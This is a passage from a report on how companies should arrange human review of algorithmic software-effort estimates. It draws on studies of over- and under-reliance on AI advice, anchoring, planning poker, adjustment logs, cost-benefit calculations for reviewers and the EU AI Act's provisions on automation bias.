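People can also trust a method too much because they are good at using it. *Performers, trackers, lemmings and the lost* (Kutsch, Maylor and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of 28 teams of six MBA students, all with at least three years' work experience, who planned and ran the simulated construction of a warehouse for a fixed price. Tutors coached the teams in scheduling, cash-flow analysis and earned value management, and checked that every team could use these tools. Earned value management compares the work completed with the time and money spent. On average, the teams forecast a profit of £97,000 but made less than £25,000.

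The teams received a progress report after each of about 20 rounds and could then revise their forecasts. Seven teams finished above their original forecast or less than 20% below it. Another seven lowered their forecasts as bad news came in, but never by enough. Eleven made only minor changes until late in the project, when their forecasts fell sharply, and three stopped reporting.

The teams relied too much on the tools when they kept their original forecasts through round after round of disappointing reports. Making those forecasts was not necessarily over-reliance, because the teams did not know that earlier groups had averaged about £10,000. In interviews, most teams expressed no doubts about the tools. One student said, "I think we have a good model here," even after changes to the plan had proved necessary.

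Kutsch and colleagues concluded that skill with the tools had strengthened a false sense of certainty. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the interviews. Every team had the same training, so there was no group with less skill for comparison, and the seven teams that met their forecasts had used the same tools. The students were also trusting a plan they had built themselves rather than advice from an algorithm. The closest parallel in effort estimation is a reviewer who chooses the model's inputs and is then reassured by how carefully she chose them.

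Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found both over-reliance and under-reliance among developers using language models. They watched seven students and seven professionals work on their own projects for an hour each, and classified 2,013 actions. They judged 56% of the actions that involved a language model to be biased, compared with 44% of the rest.

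In 102 of these actions, developers were biased towards the model's suggestion because a machine had made it. One developer, who didn't want to deal with HTML, pasted in ChatGPT's code without reading it. When the code failed, he did the same with another assistant until something worked, which took seven minutes. In 31 actions, developers favoured their own ideas or code over the model's. Another developer received a faulty answer from ChatGPT and later dismissed a correct one because he thought ChatGPT was repeating itself. Dietvorst's participants similarly gave up on a model after seeing it make a mistake.

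It is hard to tell from the percentages how much harm the biases did. Developers later undid about 30% of the biased actions involving a language model and about 29% of the unbiased ones. Some of the harm may take longer than an hour to show, since a developer who pastes in code without reading it won't notice a subtle fault. Zhou and colleagues did not compare experienced developers with novices, so their study cannot show which group is more prone to either error.

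### Whether novices over-rely and experts under-rely

A common summary of research on advice is that novices rely on it too much and experts too little. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) makes this claim, citing, for example, evidence that experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were easier to mislead. The national security professionals fit the claim about experts. So does a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, described by Allen and Choudhury, in which people who knew more about baseball used a helpful rule less and judged worse as a result.

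A recent experiment seems to support both parts of the claim. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Both groups received advice from the language model GPT-4, and the researchers arranged for 80% of it to be right. When the advice was wrong, the lay people answered wrongly 80% of the time and the tutors 70%. The published averages imply that when the advice was right, the lay people still answered wrongly about 11% of the time and the tutors about 18%. Overall, the lay people got 76% of their answers right and the tutors 72%. Both groups would have scored 80% by always following the advice.

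However, participants judged some cases without seeing any advice. When the hidden advice would have been wrong, they still gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Much of what looks like over-reliance was therefore ordinary error on difficult cases. Without advice, the tutors, who were 22 years old on average, were no more accurate than the lay people (70% compared with 71%). The experiment is a weak test of expertise because the tutors' training gave them no advantage at this task.

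Other results contradict the claim about novices. The newest IT staff rejected good suggestions about as often as the veterans, and Dietvorst's lay participants abandoned a model that was outperforming them. There is also evidence that skill helps people decide when to accept advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that expert quiz players leaned towards under-reliance, missing useful AI help in 3.9% of opportunities and following misleading help in 1.7%. The more skilled players matched their trust to the AI's performance better than the less skilled ones, with a calibration gap of 8% compared with 22%.

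The claim also tends to imply that giving advice little weight is a fault in itself, although a more accurate person should give it less weight. Under the formula for combining estimates, a senior reviewer whose errors are as widely spread as the model's should give the model's estimate a weight of 0.5. The junior in the earlier example, whose errors were three times as widely spread, should give it 0.95. If the senior actually gives it 0.25 and the junior 0.45, the junior looks more willing to take advice but falls further short of the right weight.

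Logg and colleagues found that lay people gave algorithmic advice much less weight than it deserved. In a further experiment, they told some participants that an algorithm had based its advice on the estimates of 314 people. Such advice deserves nearly all the weight, since one person's guess adds little to an average of 314, but the participants gave it a weight of only 0.34.

There is fairly good evidence that experts discount advice more than novices do, but poor evidence that novices generally follow it too much. When advice is mostly good, both groups seem to use it too little. Novices may still accept more bad advice than experts, because they are less likely to recognise it.

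None of these experiments measured how much weight senior and junior project managers give to an algorithmic estimate. Reliance may also depend on what the advice is about. FM Magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* describes an experiment in which about half the participants paid for an algorithm's advice on which machine to buy, but only about a fifth did so when choosing whom to hire, although the criteria were similar. Explaining the algorithm's benefits removed most of the difference. A software estimate is partly a judgement about people, so managers may resist it more than they would a forecast of machine costs.

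Senior people working outside their own field probably pose the greatest risk of under-reliance. A banking manager who reviews an estimate for a game engine has had a long career and is responsible for the budget, and both seem to make people resist a model's advice. A developer who has worked on a similar engine has better grounds for overruling the model but, with only three years in the profession, may be less likely to do so.

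## Arranging human review of algorithmic estimates

A company can't easily change how much its managers trust a model, but it can decide who reviews an estimate, what the reviewer sees first and what the reviewer must write down. These arrangements matter because people may approve an estimate without properly checking it. In Catalonia, officials use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagreed with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend.

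Frequent changes are no better a sign of careful review. Fildes and Goodwin observed review meetings at the four supply-chain companies whose sales forecasts appear earlier in this report (*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, 2007). On average, the companies adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts. Many of the changes were tiny, as if the forecasters wanted to show they were doing their job.

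A review is a check only if the reviewer is likely to treat a bad estimate differently from a good one. A manager who approves every estimate, or adds 10% to every estimate, does not provide that check. A company can test its reviewers with a reliance drill, an exercise to see whether people notice mistakes in AI advice (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*). For example, it could give a reviewer the game engine's COCOMO estimate with the project classed as organic instead of embedded, which cuts the figure from 490 person-months to 177. Hunter and colleagues argue for these drills using healthcare as their example, so how well they would work in software is unknown.

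### Estimating before seeing the model's number

The simplest way to protect a reviewer against anchoring is to have her write down her own estimate before she sees the model's. Telling her to ignore the model's number is probably not enough. Jørgensen describes a software experiment in which an early estimate, based on little information, strongly influenced later ones even though the researchers had told the participants not to use it.

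The direct evidence for having reviewers make their own judgement before seeing an algorithm's comes from outside software. Agudo and colleagues asked lay people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty, with help from a fictitious AI system. In the first of two experiments, 150 people judged three cases, and the system was wrong about the last one. The wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before giving their own judgement. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they answered both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate.

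The reviewer should still see the model's estimate eventually, because it often helps. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 122 questions, 46 of which an AI model had answered correctly. Seeing the model's output raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on those 46 questions. On the other 76, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

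Many software teams already use a suitable routine called planning poker. Each member privately chooses a card with an estimate, everyone reveals their cards together, and the team discusses the differences before estimating again. A company could add the model's estimate to the round and reveal it at the same time as the cards.

Bui and colleagues tried something similar in half-hour sessions, each with three developers and two language-model agents. Eight of the 12 participants agreed that the agents helped them reach consensus efficiently. But quick agreement may not be a benefit, because separate estimates are meant to expose disagreement. The researchers also did not measure the accuracy of the joint estimates.

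### Reasons for each change

A reviewer who raises an estimate from 91 person-months to 115 should record the reasons and how much each one adds. She might add 15 because a key developer is leaving and 9 for extra security testing. Writing this down discourages changes based on a vague feeling and gives other people something to check.

*Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) describes an experiment on three ways of improving how people use statistical forecasts. Accuracy improved when people had to explicitly request a change to the forecast, and also when they had to record a reason for changing it. Asking them for the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast was less successful. A company still needs to know the size of an adjustment to check later whether it helped, but requiring a reason seems more likely to improve the estimate.

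In *Practical Guidelines for Expert-Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen (2005) accepts the actual effort of similar projects as a justification for an estimate, or a formula that the organisation has validated on its own work. He rejects "The client will not accept a higher cost", as well as a team's statement that it agreed on a number and has a lot of experience. He also rejects the output of an uncalibrated model, because people may have adjusted its inputs until it matched their gut feeling.

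Written reasons can also stop two people from correcting an estimate for the same thing. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence warn of such double corrections when a forecast passes through several departments. Suppose a project manager adds 15 person-months because the key developer is leaving. Her director sees only the new total of 106, remembers that the developer is leaving and adds another 15.

A reason can be sincere and still wrong, since people easily find explanations for random events. Asking estimators to criticise their own numbers may not help much. In an experiment by Jørgensen, 13 professionals estimated a system for swapping hospital shifts and then listed reasons their estimates might be wrong. They gave an average of 4.3 reasons each but raised their estimates by only 10%, and four lowered theirs. Nobody built the system, so it is unclear whether the changes made the estimates more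 accurate.

### Averaging by rule

A company can average the reviewer's independent estimate with the model's, using weights fixed in advance. This stops her from ignoring the model or copying it. Jørgensen recommends a simple average unless one source is clearly more reliable, because companies rarely know beforehand which estimate will be closest. In the four studies of combined estimates in his 2007 review, the combinations were on average about as accurate as the best single method.

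The benefit of averaging estimates depends on the sources making different mistakes, as the formula for combining estimates showed. *Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) simulated an expert, an analogy method, a formula and an AI system. When their errors were independent, the simple average had about 40% less error than the best single estimator. When the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average had only about 1% less error, and at 0.8 it had 8% more.

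A fixed average also weakens a well-founded correction. If a reviewer knows that the only developer who understands the payment code is leaving, and correctly raises the estimate from 91 person-months to 130, averaging brings it back down to about 110. The rule therefore needs an exception for specific facts that the model was not given. Unless reviewers have to give a written reason, they could claim the exception for every project.

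### Choosing the reviewer

The best candidates to review an estimate have worked on similar projects and have a record of accurate estimates, although past accuracy is only a modest guide. Few companies seem to check past accuracy. Jørgensen asked 18 experienced project leaders how they chose estimators, and all looked for relevant experience, but only four considered how accurate people's earlier estimates had been.

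Jørgensen describes a team that estimated a complex project at about 17,000 hours, with a maximum of 20,000. The leader then asked a member with considerable domain expertise about similar projects. The member recalled that they had taken at least 40,000 hours, and said that about a quarter had failed completely. He had been on the team all along, but his experience did not affect the estimate until the leader asked about those projects.

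In the same article, Jørgensen reports that at a web-development company, the average error fell from 54% to 35% when estimation teams asked for the opinions of people in different roles.

For the game engine, the company could ask the developer who remembers a similar engine to estimate the number of person-months, and ask the banking manager to look for missing work such as testing. Neither should have the final say if they badly want the project to go ahead. Jørgensen warns that such people are unlikely to be realistic, even if they have the most relevant experience.

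A checklist may make up for some missing experience. Jørgensen quotes one that includes questions about whether the estimate is consistent with results on other projects and whether the situation has changed since the estimate was prepared. He found no study of how checklists affect the accuracy of software estimates, but in one medical study a checklist helped general radiologists read mammograms as well as specialists.

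### Holding estimators to account

The main evidence on accountability in software is Lederer and Prasad's (1993) survey of managers and other professionals at 112 organisations, *Information Systems Software Cost Estimating*. Respondents reported finishing only one project in four within the estimate. Estimates were more accurate where the estimator also developed the system, where managers monitored projects carefully, and where performance evaluations considered success in meeting estimates. Organisations with sophisticated estimating software were less successful at preventing large overruns, the opposite of what the Dutch survey suggested.

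A later analysis of the same survey, *Software management and cost estimating error* (Lederer and Prasad, 2000), tested how these practices might influence one another. Only the use of estimates in performance evaluations still predicted greater accuracy, while basing estimates on an algorithm did not. Lederer and Prasad concluded that making people more accountable may be the most effective approach, even if nobody can tell them how to estimate better.

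The survey can't show that accountability made the estimates more accurate. Only 29% of the organisations approached responded, and the answers came from people describing their own workplaces. Accountability could also bring estimates closer to actual results without improving anyone's judgement. A manager whose bonus depends on meeting the estimate may set a high one and let the work fill the time, as it did in Abdel-Hamid's simulation.

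Strong pressure to be accurate may make estimates worse. Jørgensen cites psychological experiments in which people judged less accurately when they felt personally responsible or were paid for accuracy, apparently mainly on difficult questions. He recommends making accuracy part of a project's evaluation but avoiding strong rewards and punishments. A company should also assess reviewers' reasons, because if it blames them only for overruns, they will soon learn to raise every estimate.

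### Keeping a log

To find out whether reviews help, a company needs a record of the model's original estimate, the reviewer's independent estimate, the final estimate, the reasons for any change and the actual effort. It can then calculate what each adjustment achieved:

Gain from adjustment = |model's estimate − actual| − |final estimate − actual|

If the model estimates 91 person-months, the reviewer raises the estimate to 115 and the project takes 110, the adjustment reduces the error from 19 person-months to 5, a gain of 14. A negative gain means that the adjustment made the estimate worse.

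In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Good records can reveal which kinds of adjustment improve accuracy. Fildes and Goodwin found that adjustments in three of the companies reduced the mean absolute percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Allowing only downward adjustments would have reduced it by more than 20 points, because over a third of the upward ones went in the wrong direction.

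The log must also record what each number represents. At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments seemed to double MAPE from 32% to 65%, but the staff were often choosing a stock level that sales would rarely exceed rather than predicting the most likely sales. A software manager who turns an estimate of the most likely effort into a safe budget would look inaccurate for the same reason.

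If possible, the people recording the actual hours should not see the estimate, since it could influence both their work and their records. In an experiment by Saklamaeva and Pavlič (*Effort Estimation in Agile Software Development*, 2024), 18 students recorded their time without access to an AI tool's estimates. The estimates were too high for five of the six pieces of work compared.

GAO's *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process*, guidance from the US government's audit office, recommends updating an estimate with actual costs as work proceeds and examining why they differ. This gives a company some information before a long project ends. The log probably won't make individuals much better at estimating, given that lessons-learned sessions made no difference to the accuracy of 20 developers. It is mainly useful for learning which reviewers and kinds of adjustment the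 company should trust.

### Sprint planning with and without AI

*Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026) reports an experiment that tested several of these ideas together. It compared three ways of planning the same website landing page at Vierra Digital, an agency with 35–50 staff. Three six-person teams each built the page in three two-week sprints. The teams had similar levels of agile experience, averaging 3.2 years.

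- **AI only:** The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the whole plan, including the estimates and a list of risks, and the team carried it out.
- **Human only:** The team used planning poker and discussed the risks without AI.
- **Hybrid:** Claude drafted the task list, forecast and list of risks. The team then checked the estimates and held a compulsory session to write down its assumptions and find risks that Claude had missed.

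During the second sprint, every team had to deal with the same request to replace a ready-made animation library with a custom one.

| | AI only | Human only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | 8.3% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Risks listed in advance | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Risk capture rate | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| Share of work redone | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Hours to recover from the change | 6.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
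| Planning time, in hours | 0.38 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Total completion time, in hours | 78.5 | 91 | 82 |
| Total cost | $4,229 | $4,879 | $4,272 |

The risk capture rate is the number of risks a team listed in advance, as a percentage of those that materialised. The client also preferred the hybrid team's page without knowing how each team had planned its work.

One mistake accounts for much of the difference in rework. Claude chose a styling framework that was incompatible with components the client required, and the AI-only team lost 7.2 hours when it discovered this late. The human-only team foresaw the problem and set aside 1.5 hours to check for it. Caraeni and colleagues think Claude missed such risks because its training data didn't include them. More likely, nobody had given it enough information about the client's systems, in which case better input might have helped as much as human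 review.

The results are encouraging but weak evidence for the hybrid method. With only one team per method, the hybrid team may simply have been better. The paper's significance tests cannot rule this out, because three sprints by the same team are not independent tests. The researchers also designed the hybrid procedure after seeing the other two results, so they could target the weaknesses they had just found on the same job.

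The difference in forecast error is small in absolute terms. If the percentages refer to total hours, the AI-only and human-only forecasts were each off by about 6.5 hours, and the hybrid forecast was off by about 3 hours.

The risk percentages for the three teams have different bases, implying totals of 11, 14 and 15 risks. Measured against 15 risks, the rates would be 27%, 73% and 87%, which leaves the order unchanged. The paper also gives the hybrid team 100% in every category of risk, which is inconsistent with the team's overall rate of 86.7%.

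The hybrid plan's low cost is uncertain as well. Caraeni and colleagues priced its 1.8 hours of planning at $47 an hour, the rate for one person. If the 1.8 hours were a meeting that all six people attended, the hybrid method cost about 11% more than AI-only planning, not 1%.

The experiment can't show whether expertise matters in such a review, because the teams had similar experience. It also can't separate the value of Claude's draft from that of the required search for missing risks. A team working without AI might have done just as well if it had searched its own plan in the same way.

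### Investigating disagreement

A company can save time by reviewing only the estimates most likely to be wrong. Ihsine and Ihsine propose comparing a model's output with a separate group judgement and, if the two are far apart, investigating before anyone commits to the work. Their framework applies this to scores for ranking software features, but the same principle could work for effort estimates. For example, a company could accept a model's estimate of 91 person-months if the team's estimate is 95, but investigate if the team's is 150. Jørgensen similarly recommended in 2004 seeking more information or another independent expert when two separately produced estimates differ greatly.

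Ihsine and Ihsine tested the trigger only on simulated data. They generated 6,000 proposals in each of 30 runs. The model's errors were random, with an extra error on 15% of proposals to represent outdated information. The trigger flagged the 20% of proposals on which the model and the group disagreed most. About 68% of the flagged proposals were also among the 20% with the largest model errors, compared with 20% for flagging at random.

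Disagreement predicted the largest model errors with an AUC of 0.908, meaning that a proposal with one of these errors had about a 91% chance of showing more disagreement than a proposal without one. The AUC fell to between 0.879 and 0.887 when the model and the group shared some of their errors.

The simulation favoured the trigger because the group was more accurate than the model and did not have the outdated information. In those conditions, a company could simply use the group's figure. If the group were less accurate than the model, many investigations would find only the group's mistakes. Ihsine and Ihsine disclose that their company sells software based on the framework.

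Agreement does not show that an estimate is right either. The 14 Dutch project leaders agreed closely with one of their tools on a figure far above the actual effort, so the trigger would have let their estimates through.

### When a review is worth its cost

Expert review pays when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost. The calculation has to include the good estimates that the reviewer spoils:

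Expected saving = p × c × L − (1 − p) × f × M − K

Here p is the chance that the model's estimate is seriously wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong estimate, and L is the loss if nobody corrects it. f is the chance that the reviewer overrides a good estimate, M is the loss from doing so, and K is the cost of the review.

Evidence from medicine gives a rough idea of how much experience might affect c. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. The review points out that experience reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

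This example is invented, but its correction rates roughly match those of the least and most experienced radiologists. A software company's model is seriously wrong on 20% of projects. An uncorrected error costs $100,000, and spoiling a good estimate costs $60,000. A junior reviewer costs $1,000 per estimate and corrects 20% of the errors. A senior reviewer costs $3,000 per estimate and corrects 45%.

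| Reviewer | Loss from uncorrected errors | Loss from spoiled estimates | Cost of review | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Junior, overrides 5% of good estimates | $16,000 | $2,400 | $1,000 | $19,400 |
| Senior, overrides 5% of good estimates | $11,000 | $2,400 | $3,000 | $16,400 |
| Senior, overrides 15% of good estimates | $11,000 | $7,200 | $3,000 | $21,200 |

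The senior reviewer saves the company $3,600 per project if she rarely overrides good estimates. If she overrides 15% of them, the company would do better with the junior reviewer or with no review at all, even though she finds just as many errors. She stops being worth her cost when she overrides more than one good estimate in eight.

Such a rate is quite plausible. The IT staff in Allen and Choudhury's experiment rejected 16% of the tool's correct suggestions and accepted 63% of its wrong ones. With a reviewer who had those rates, this company's expected loss would be $20,280 before her pay, slightly more than with no review. The experiment used help tickets, though, which are very different from project estimates, so a company should use rates from its own log.

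The answer also changes as models improve. If this company's model were seriously wrong on only 5% of projects, the careful senior reviewer would save $2,250 by correcting errors and lose $2,850 by making good estimates worse, so her review would lose money even if it were free. The company should then ask her to review only estimates with signs of trouble, such as a large disagreement or a fact the model was not given.

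Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use a model if they can change its output. In *Putting a human in the loop*, a 2024 experiment, 66% of participants chose an algorithm's recommendation over another person's when they could not change it. Allowing adjustments raised this share by seven percentage points but reduced accuracy. A company that gives managers this freedom to win their support should take the lost accuracy into account.

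### The EU's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. They must also be able to disregard or override the output. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 delayed it until 2 December 2027 for systems used in the areas the Act lists as high-risk.

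Estimating software effort is not one of those areas, so an estimating tool normally falls outside Article 14. But the list does include some uses in employment, so a company could bring its tool under the rule by using it to evaluate individual developers' performance, or to assign tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits.
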